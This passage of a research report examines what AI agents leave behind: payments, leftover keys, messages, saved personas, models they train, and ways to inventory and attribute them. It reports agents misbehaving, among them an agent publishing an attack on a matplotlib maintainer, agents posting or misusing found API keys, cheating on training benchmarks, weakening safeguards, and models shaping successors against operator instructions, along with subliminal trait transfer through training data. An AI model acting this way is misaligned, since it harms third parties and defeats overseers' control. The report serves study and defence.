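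Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, also allows purchases when the user isn't present. The user signs an instruction in advance, such as "buy the printer if its price falls below $150", and the agent can act on it days later.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, designed its x402 protocol for software that pays for things directly. When an agent requests a web page or data, the website replies with a price. The agent's software signs a payment from its wallet, and the website sends the page or data. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can usually spend the whole balance, so keeping little money in it is a simple precaution.

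A spending limit should cover the total as well as each purchase. With a limit of $20 per purchase, a scheduled agent that buys something every hour can spend $480 a day. A total limit of $100 would stop it after five $20 purchases, even if nobody is watching.

An agent is not a legal person, so the money it spends normally belongs to the person or company that holds the account. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A user might therefore owe money for a forgotten subscription that an agent started a year earlier.

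An agent that keeps a copy of a cryptocurrency wallet's key can move the funds even though they belong to someone else. There may be no bank that can reverse the payment.

### Forgotten access and deliberate accumulation

Like the old key in the sales-report example, credentials and money widen what a later optimizer can do. Let *A* be the actions already available to an agent, *B* the actions that an old key adds, and *s* the score the agent is trying to raise. Then

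max of *s* over (*A* ∪ *B*) ≥ max of *s* over *A*

because the agent can always ignore the key. The best result by the agent's own score can only stay the same or improve, but the user may end up worse off. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its number of open support tickets. An agent that can only read the tickets has to suggest solutions. If it finds an old key that also allows deletion, it could clear the backlog in a minute by deleting every ticket.

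Most leftover access probably remains because nobody revoked it. If a company runs 100 sessions a day and one in 50 leaves a permanent key, 730 keys will have built up after a year. If each key expires after 30 days, only about 60 will work at any time. These rates are invented, but the number of working keys is always roughly the number created each day times the number of days each one lasts.

As with scheduled jobs, expiry dates are less effective against an agent that deliberately renews its access. An investigator could look for an agent that requests more access than its task needs, saves credentials where later sessions will find them, or explains how to use them. The agent that posted instructions on GitHub deliberately did the last of these. But AISI thinks that agent was basically trying to complete its challenge, and cannot yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were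 real.

One way to prevent both problems is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Separate software can hold the database key and add it to approved requests, so the agent never has a key to save or publish. The agent could still misuse the database during its session. This also doesn't address accounts that an agent opens for itself, as Mythos 5 did, because the company may not know they exist.

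## Messages and commitments to people

Once a customer has read an email from an agent, the company can't take it back the way it can revoke an API key the agent left behind. The customer may have booked a flight because of the email, told a friend about it or saved a copy.

### After an agent sends a message

Suppose an agent emails a caterer on Friday to say that 40 people are coming to Monday's lunch. By Saturday, the caterer has bought the food and hired a helper. If the agent then learns that only 14 people are coming, it can send a correction, but the caterer still has too much food. If the agent had only written the wrong number in a file, it could have fixed the number before anyone read it.

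The caterer also does things the agent never specified, such as choosing a menu, comparing suppliers and moving another job to Tuesday, and may write back to ask about allergies. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, agents answered routine emails by themselves and asked their owners about unusual ones, so a reply like this could start new work after the original task was over.

| Kind of message | Example | What readers may do | What it takes to undo |
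|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "40 people are coming" | Plan around it | A correction that arrives before they act |
| Request | "Please hire a helper" | Do it, refuse, or ask why | Stopping the work and paying for what is done |
| Promise | "We'll pay you by Friday" | Spend money because of it | Keeping it, or covering the loss |
| Public accusation | "This caterer cheats people" | Repeat it or avoid the caterer | Reaching strangers whom the agent can't identify |

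The person who receives a promise may remember it when the agent doesn't. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent called Mira moved a file for a researcher. A second agent, Doug, had refused the same request and warned Mira that it looked like manipulation. Mira announced that it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of this commitment in Mira's memory files. Mira's owner could have relied on a policy that was not carried over to the next session.

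Ding and colleagues argue that each commitment an agent makes to outsiders must remain traceable to the stored information that authorized it. If an agent promises a weekly sales summary, for example, it needs to leave at least a record that a later session will load, and probably a scheduled job.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

A company can owe money for what its software tells a customer, even if no employee approved the statement. A British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims decided such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

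After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights there and back for about $1,600, applied for the reduction within a week, and kept a screenshot. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still didn't get the refund.

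Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
- the statement was untrue or misleading;
- the company made it negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never supplied them. Rivers ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

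Air Canada could change the chatbot's answer for later customers, but Moffatt had already bought the tickets. If the airline had sent a correction before Moffatt booked, the claim would probably have failed, because relying on the chatbot would no longer have been reasonable. The requirement that reliance be reasonable should also protect a company from someone who deliberately tricks its chatbot into offering a free flight.

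Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the decision an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars about *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

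Rivers did not decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. That question could matter more for agents that negotiate. If an agent agrees to sell a $150 printer for $100 and the customer accepts, the customer may be able to insist on that price even if they lost nothing by relying on it. Most US states already accept that software can form a contract, as the discussion of agents' spending explained.

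### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Moffatt's dispute was with an identifiable company that could pay. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on a person, and at first nobody knew who was running the agent.

The agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for people new to programming. The agent described its response in a public log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked through Shambaugh's past work and found at least seven accepted changes of the same type. One of them had made some code 25 percent faster, while the agent put its own improvement at 36 percent. It wrote an article accusing Shambaugh of hypocrisy, published it on its website, and posted a link under the closed proposal.

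The log contains lessons such as "Research is weaponizable". It also lists next steps that a later session could have used to continue the dispute: watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for AI contributors' rights.

Much of what is known about the setup comes from Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts that includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator. The agent ran in OpenClaw on a separate virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies. The operator had told the agent to create scheduled jobs for finding projects, proposing changes and checking for mentions, and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". So a reply from a maintainer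 could set off further work with no human involved.

The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied only "you should act more professional".

A persona file also shaped the agent's behavior. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", along with a rule against being unpleasant to people. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had first appeared, so an earlier session may have written an instruction that led to the attack.

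Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 percent. He gives 20 percent to the operator ordering or approving the article, and 5 percent to a human pretending to be an AI. He found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence about who chose to attack, because the operator could have sent a message at any point and the only available activity records come from GitHub.

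The agent later published an apology but left the article up. According to Shambaugh, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the piece and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot invented them because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it.

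The maintainers kept the proposal closed despite the attack, and after more discussion decided that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. Shambaugh quickly published his own version of events and thinks it has worked "for now", though he points out that he knew how these agents operate and had hours to spend on a response. He also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as evidence. The account was inactive by the time he published the operator's statement, but people were still retelling the story months later, including in Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

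### Six names and a false alarm

An agent can also harm people's reputations or privacy when it has no quarrel with them. Shapira and colleagues told their agents to introduce themselves to members of the lab by email. One agent, Ash, then posted an account of its first week of emails on the chat service Discord and on Moltbook, naming six researchers without asking them.

One of the six, Alex, complained on Discord, then rejected every remedy Ash offered to see how far it would go. Ash first offered to remove his name from the post. It then deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, and eventually agreed to leave the server, which only an administrator could arrange. But it refused to delete its main memory file. Ash announced "I'm done responding" over a dozen times but kept answering whenever someone new wrote to it, because it had no way to block messages. It stayed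 on the server after its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash.

A public post led to a complaint, which led to the deletion of names from the agent Ash's memory files. The deletions didn't affect any copies that readers of the post might have kept. The names also remained in Ash's current conversation, and another researcher caught Ash admitting that it knew Alex. Ash's later sessions, however, would start without information about people they might need to email.

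In a later test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner, told Ash a made-up story about a dangerous man, and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed the warning to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post. Within minutes, several recipients asked the researcher about the email. This is a hopeful sign, but the recipients were taking part in a study of misbehaving agents and had more reason than most people to be suspicious.

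### Personas that users save and spread

Some people save a chatbot's text because they care about the persona it seems to come from. A persona is a character that a model plays, with its own name, style and opinions. Users can store a persona on another company's system or post it on a forum, which an ordinary chatbot can't do itself.

Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), reports on hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" an AI. Most cases seemed to begin with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they became much more common in April 2025. Many of these AI personas talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Users posted long manifestos for them, and some hoped that later models would train on the text. They also shared what Lopez calls seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in any chat. A spore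 is a fuller description of one persona, which lets a user recreate it in a new conversation or on another company's model.

Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. One commenter on the post describes recreating the same persona in models from several companies with a short string of symbols, although models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. These tests are informal, but they fit what is known about OpenClaw's persona files, since a page of text is often enough to make a model play a role.

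In reply to commenters, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases and guesses that the total is between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The recorded cases come from people who post in public, so they would not include someone who saved a persona, lost interest after a week and never mentioned it.

Lopez goes further and interprets the persona as itself a kind of agent that gets users to promote its interests. Lopez considers it a parasite when the user is harmed, which Lopez believes happens in most cases, and adds that biological parasites don't need to intend anything.

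One commenter objects that the users may be acting on their own wishes. Someone who believes that a persona is conscious and about to disappear might save it out of kindness, and that is still their choice even if the belief is mistaken. Another commenter compares the model to a mirror that enlarges ideas people already have. Lopez replies that users' consent doesn't settle whether the persona is behaving like a parasite, and that the chatbot often encouraged the inflated sense of importance that motivates users.

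Most of these users didn't seem to Lopez like people who would have started such a project, yet their projects were remarkably similar, which suggests that the model contributed a lot. But some personas opposed the spiral ideas, and those seemed to copy their users' opinions. The similarity could also come from people using the same model and sharing the same seeds. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts, which seems the right way to make progress.

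Selection could explain much of the spread without settling this dispute. If people test many seeds and repost the ones that work, the surviving seeds will get better at producing personas that people want to repost, whether or not the personas are conscious or any model aims to persist. In this report's terms, such seeds carry optimization forward through people's selection.

Campaigns to keep old models raise a similar question. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, connects the Keep4o movement to a model that spread itself "through human hosts". That wording assumes that the model used people to spread itself, which is disputed. People also campaign to save local cafés and canceled television series without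 being controlled by them. GPT-4o's warm style may well have influenced users by making them more attached to it, but that isn't evidence that the model intended to avoid retirement.

### How far a person will carry a message

A message can advance an agent's goal more than any file can if the reader adopts the goal, because a person can do things that a script or a note cannot. For example, an agent that can't pass a bank's identity check might persuade someone who can pass it to help. A helpful person can also change the plan when it fails, recruit friends and keep going for months.

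Many people who read an agent's message won't do what it asks. The matplotlib maintainers kept the agent's code out, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured also refused. Even someone who agrees to a request may forget it or think of an objection a few days later, whereas a scheduled job runs the same instructions every night.

This suggests that a single message usually does little to carry a goal forward, and that a continuing conversation does much more. The users in Lopez's account talked to their personas day after day, so the model could renew their interest and help with the next step. An agent with a scheduled job that checks for replies has a similar advantage because it can answer each objection.

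The best time to stop a harmful message is before the agent sends it. MJ Rathbun's operator could have asked to see every article and public comment before the agent posted it. Reviewing them would have taken a few minutes a day, but the operator had set up the agent to avoid this kind of work.

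## Models that agents train or fine-tune

An agent has more direct influence over a model it trains than over a person who reads its messages. The person can decide not to act on a message, but training changes the weights that determine how the model behaves.

### Where an agent can shape a model

Suppose a company asks an agent to make a small model that sorts support mail by urgency. The agent fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on examples of one task. During training, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights. The agent can influence the result in at least five ways.

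| What the agent does | In this example | Possible effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses or writes data | It picks 5,000 old emails and invents 1,000 more | The model does badly on billing questions if few of the emails mention billing |
| Labels or grades | It marks each email as urgent or not | The model copies the agent's idea of urgency |
| Sets the reward | It gives a point for every urgent email the model catches | With no penalty for false alarms, the model learns to mark everything urgent |
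| Changes the training code | It cuts every email to 100 words to save time | The model never learns from requests at the end of long emails |
| Chooses a checkpoint | It keeps one of ten | The company gets the version that did best on the agent's chosen test |

Choosing a checkpoint gives the agent the least freedom, because it can only pick from versions that training has already produced. Setting the reward can give it much more, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well, including behavior that isn't in any of the examples.

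*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of Claude Opus 4.5 training a small Google model to be better at programming, with a limit of ten hours. The agent found a public set of exercises, wrote the training code, and added a filter to remove exercises that contained functions from the final test. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and would have taken almost 15 hours, so the command timed out at 38 percent. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then tried 30,000 and submitted that version. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent, and using Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

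An agent can also influence models it never trains. Developers collect web pages, code and logs as training data, so an agent's text can end up in a later model's data without anyone intending it. A web crawl could pick up the article attacking Scott Shambaugh. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in training text can be self-fulfilling, making models more or less aligned. One article among billions of pages probably has very little effect, but thousands of agents publishing similar text could have more.

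### A preference hidden in numbers

A developer might filter an agent's text before training on it, to keep out anything unwanted. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass through such a filter, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats."
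2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The resulting data doesn't mention cats.
3. Researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small open Qwen model. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

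Their explanation is a theorem about one small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training on the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, and if the student is reducing the squared difference, its step is

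s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The product of the two changes shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's change was a small step to reduce some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it about the same.

A toy model with two weights illustrates this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). Training moves the teacher to (3, 1). On the unrelated input (1, −2), the teacher then outputs 3 − 2 = 1 and the student outputs 0. One training step of size 0.1 towards the teacher's output moves the student to (0.1, −0.2). The student's second weight has moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of their weight changes is positive, 3 × 0.1 + 1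 × (−0.2) = 0.1, so the student has moved in the teacher's direction overall. A student that started at (5, 0) would output 5 on the same input, so the same training step would change its weights by (−0.4, 0.8). The dot product with the teacher's change would then be −0.4.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and real training takes thousands of steps. It neither predicts nor rules out transfer between models with different starting points.

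### Replications and limits

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is necessary because unrelated networks would connect the same pattern in the numbers to different traits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with Pythia and OLMo, small open models with published versions that differ in only one respect. They trained students on numbers from teachers that favored an animal, and control students on numbers from ordinary models. The table gives the share of students that favored the animal more than every control did, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

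| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the data, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and one is Pythia and the other OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

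So transfer can occur without a shared start, but it is much weaker. (Among the OLMo models, sharing only the initial weights gave no clear advantage over sharing only the training data.)

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the preference is carried by how often the teacher starts a sequence with each number. When they randomized every number in the data and preserved only these frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, and OLMo students 5 to 36 percent. In earlier experiments on chat models, similar changes had removed most of the effect.

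In another of their experiments, the student wrote all the text itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would give to each possible next token. Students still acquired the teacher's preference, more consistently and with less training than students trained on numbers. An agent that grades a model's text could therefore pass on a trait without writing any training examples. But a full set of probabilities contains far more information than a grade of 7 out of 10, so ordinary grading may transfer much less.

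The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy answered a set of unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters, though still far worse than the teacher. The training had no effect on a student from a different base model, which scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

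It is less clear what the student learns about the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most experiments use a teacher that loves its target, such as owls, so they can't distinguish a student that has learned to love owls from one that is just more likely to mention them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a teacher that likes emerald might produce a student that likes some other shade of green.

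### How well agents train models

People designed the training runs in these experiments, whereas PostTrainBench measures how well agents can run the training themselves. An agent gets one of four small base models and ten hours on one high-end processor to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, which cover subjects such as school mathematics and health advice. It has to find data, choose a method and submit the trained model. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and a language model checks for cheating.

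In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The developers' own finished versions of these models scored 51.1 percent. The untrained models reached 18.1 percent when their prompts included a few worked examples, so part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one Google model to score 89 percent on a test of writing correct tool calls, while Google's finished version scored 67 percent. Google had trained its version for many uses, and the agent had to train for only one.

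Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. Others found API keys and used them to generate training data without permission. The last case involves two kinds of artifact, because the agents used a key that someone left behind to make training data for a new model.

Scores have risen since March. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

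| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.5% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% |
| The developer's finished version | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 percent of the gap between the untrained model and the finished one. Opus 4.6 closed 36 percent in March, but that was an average over all four base models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

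Developers are also training agents specifically to train models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks in model training, so that the agent's weights store the skill. The paper also mentions DataMaster, which saves evidence from each attempt in a memory for later attempts.

### Agents inside AI companies

The largest training runs happen inside AI companies, which publish only broad estimates of what their agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent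 of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. OpenAI also reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt, under human supervision (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Claude did at least large parts of the work in more than 90 percent of cases, but did none of it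 with full autonomy.

An obvious weakness of this estimate is that Claude was judging its own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. Separate copies of Claude then rated the level of automation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, provides an outside check in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

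These figures cover all kinds of research work, from fixing bugs to analyzing results. They don't measure how often an agent chose the data or the reward for a new model, the choices that would most affect what the agent passes on to that model.

### Whether agents pass on their own aims

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of deliberate influence. Researchers trained models to identify with a particular thing, such as their weights, model family or goal, and then gave them written scenarios about building a successor. When the successor could count as the same self, these models made it a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instructions. In a second scenario, the models decided how common each kind of self-image would be in the successor's training data. They raised their own kind to half of the data in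 67 to 88 percent of responses, depending on their self-image.

However, models without this special training left the successor to the operator in 96 percent of responses and made it a continuation of themselves in 4 percent. These results are a better guide to ordinary models. The scenarios also involved no real training, and a model might behave differently when it has data to choose and a test score to raise. The cheating on PostTrainBench happened in real training runs, but it was aimed at raising the test score and is no evidence that the agents wanted the new models to share their aims.

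Accidental transfer has stronger support, at least for simple traits. An agent that has learned to cheat on tests could write harmless-looking data for a new version of the same model, and the new version might become more likely to cheat. But the number experiments transferred a fondness for owls, which is much simpler than an aim that guides behavior across many tasks, and they don't show that an aim would transfer as easily. The decline in safety after models trained on their own problems, described earlier, is more relevant in practice, although it may reflect lost caution more than a transferred aim.

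A company that fine-tunes many models from one base has more reason to worry about hidden signals than one that trains each generation from scratch, but training from scratch doesn't remove the risk. Tang and colleagues mention two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered everyday text, which can convey more meaning than numbers.

### What a trained model can carry forward

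A trained model can carry optimization forward more fully than any other artifact in this report. Unlike the mail sorter, a coding model trained by an agent can plan, use tools and solve problems the agent never encountered. It can also write skills, schedule jobs and train further models.

But the new model's goals may not match its trainer's. For example, a mail sorter might learn to mark everything urgent, which its trainer didn't want. An agent that tried to pass on its own aims would face the same difficulty. *Alignment Pretraining* quotes a fictional scenario in which an AI must solve "its own alignment problem" before it can safely build a successor.

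The Decoder also reports Anthropic's warning that if AI systems fully take over their own development, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". Whether they do depends partly on selection. As an invented example, suppose each new model acquires 60 percent of a bad habit from the model that wrote its training data. After five generations, about 8 percent (0.6⁵) of the habit is left. But if the habit also raises test scores, so that choosing the best-scoring checkpoint doubles its strength each time, each generation multiplies it by 1.2, and after five it is about 2.5 times as strong as at the start. This suggests that a habit of cheating on tests is more likely to last than a preference for owls, which wouldn't raise scores.

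A new model has little effect until somebody puts it to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of September 2026 says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. This is an important safeguard because a company can test a model for weeks before release and keep the old one if something looks wrong. Such review is less effective against traits that nobody thinks to test for, and small models may not get it at all. An agent with permission to update a company's mail-sorting model could replace its weights without any person deciding to release the new version.

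## Listing and attributing what agents leave behind

An organization can undo what an agent left behind only if somebody notices it, whether it is an unwanted change to a mail-sorting model, a forgotten timer, or a promise emailed to a customer. The organization therefore needs an inventory of what each session left and a record of who or what made each item.

### Four ways to build an inventory

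The most direct way to list what an agent left behind is to compare the machine before and after the session. Before the session, software computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. When the agent stops, the software computes the hashes again and lists every file that is new, missing or different. It can compare timers, running processes and user accounts in the same way. On a busy machine, the list will also include changes made by other people and programs. The comparison misses everything outside the machine and anything the agent created and removed during the session, such as a file of customer names that it uploaded and then deleted.

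The harness can also log every tool call, including those that send emails or open accounts. But the log might show only that the agent ran a program called setup.py, and that program could have started a service or created a key. The log also omits later effects. For example, a log of the Mythos 5 session described earlier would show the upload of the malicious package, but not every system that installed it.

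Someone can query outside services to find an agent's effects on them. A cloud company can list the servers an account is renting, and a mail provider can list sent messages. This doesn't help with services nobody knew the agent was using, such as the email provider where Mythos 5 opened an account. It also works poorly when an agent logs in as its user, because the service then records both sets of actions under one name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that agents running under a user's local account can impersonate the user, which makes it hard to prove later who did what.

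The last method is to search for copies of something sensitive, such as a key or a customer's name, in code repositories, shared documents and backups. NIST says that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, ordinary text files and logs. A search for the exact text will miss a screenshot, a reworded version or a copy in a stranger's inbox. Missed copies matter more for personal information, such as a customer's medical history, than for keys, because revoking a key disables every copy.

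Using two methods together gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose the log shows 40 artifacts, the outside services list 30, and 24 appear in both. If the methods were independent, the total would be about

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different artifacts, so about four would be missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Here it will usually underestimate the total, because an artifact that is hard to find with one method is often hard to find with the other.

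### A manifest for one session

A manifest is an inventory with enough detail for someone to remove each item. Suppose a museum's office manager asks an agent to send the city council the museum's visitor numbers every Monday. The agent writes a script and sets a timer to run it. It creates an API key for the ticketing service and saves it in a settings file. It also pastes the key into an online guide for colleagues and emails a council officer to promise the first report next week.

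All five entries in the manifest have the same creator, "coding agent, acting for the office manager", and the same session number, 0412. The table gives the other fields, and its last column shows whether comparing the museum's computer before and after the session would find the artifact.

| Artifact | Trigger | Permissions | Expiry | How to remove it | Found locally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
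| Report script | The timer | Sends email as the museum | None | Delete the file | Yes |
| Timer | Mondays at 8 a.m. | Runs programs as the manager | None | Delete the timer | Yes |
| API key in the settings file | The script logs in | Reads all ticket sales | One year | Revoke it at the ticketing service | Yes |
| Copy of the key in the online guide | A reader uses it | Reads all ticket sales | One year | Revoke the key, then edit the guide | No |
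| Email to the council | The officer reads it | None | None | Send a correction | No |

With only the local comparison, the manager could delete the script, the timer and the settings file and believe the cleanup was finished. But colleagues could still read the ticket sales, and the officer would still expect a report on Monday.

The manifest also needs to link artifacts to each other. The script will send about 50 emails a year, none of which existed when session 0412 ended. If each email carries the script's name and the session number, someone who finds a wrong figure can trace it to the script.

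It is safer for the harness to record each item's creator, session and time than for the agent to write the whole manifest, because the agent might leave things out by mistake or on purpose. The agent would then add only what the harness can't record, such as its reason for making the item.

### How much agent-written code has a label

Programmers already keep something like a manifest for code. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, stores each commit with an author and a message. A coding agent can end the message with a trailer such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", and GitHub then displays Claude as a co-author (*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, 2026).

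These labels are easy to lose. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code users can replace the trailer with any text and Cursor users can turn it off. Microsoft's code editor changed its default setting for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases. An agent may also submit work through a person's account, so *AgenTag* (2026) calls the account an unreliable sign of authorship.

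We usually can't tell how many labels are missing, because nobody knows how much of the code agents wrote. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an exception, a repository of computer-checked mathematical proofs in which language-model sessions made all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of them, or 28.4 percent, list an agent as author or co-author. Early in the project, agents ran on developers' own computers and used the Git identities already set up there, so their commits look like the developers' work. The team configured separate agent identities later. This is a single unusual project, and other repositories may have a very different rate, but it shows that a count of labels can miss most agent commits even when nobody is trying to hide them.

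A missing label is different from a statement that no agent took part. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, students could write "Agent: none" in a commit. The researchers classified a specification as human-written only if its commit included that declaration, and they put specifications with no declaration in a third group.

### Recognizing work without a label

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software can identify agents' commits once the labels are removed. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories, masked the agents' names and other obvious markers, and trained several detectors. They then tested the detectors on repositories that were not in the training data.

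The best detector, which looks at the words in the message and the code, reached an AUC of 0.859. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would give 0.5. But agents made only 5.9 percent of the commits in the test, or 59 in a typical batch of 1,000. The detector would flag about 88 commits in that batch, of which 29 would be the agents' and 59 would carry no sign of an agent. It would miss the other 30 agent commits.

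Some of those 59 false alarms may be correct detections, because the "human" group includes any agent commit that never had a label. Even so, a maintainer could not fairly reject someone's work on this evidence.

The detector also depends heavily on features that an agent or its user could easily change, such as message length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people. The table shows how the same kind of detector did in harder tests.

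| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Message and code | 0.859 |
| Code only | 0.716 |
| Claude Code and human commits of similar size | 0.600 |
| Claude Code, with none of its commits in the training data | 0.524 |

On a smaller sample, GPT-6 Sol, given 16 labeled examples, scored 0.802, about the same as a detector that used simple measures such as message length.

The detector in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) scored much higher, at 97.2 percent, on the easier task of identifying which of five known agents had submitted a proposed change. All the candidates were agents, so it didn't have to distinguish them from people. *AgenTag* offers a way to add a new agent from a few labeled examples without retraining the detector. This should help with unfamiliar products, though somebody still has to collect those examples.

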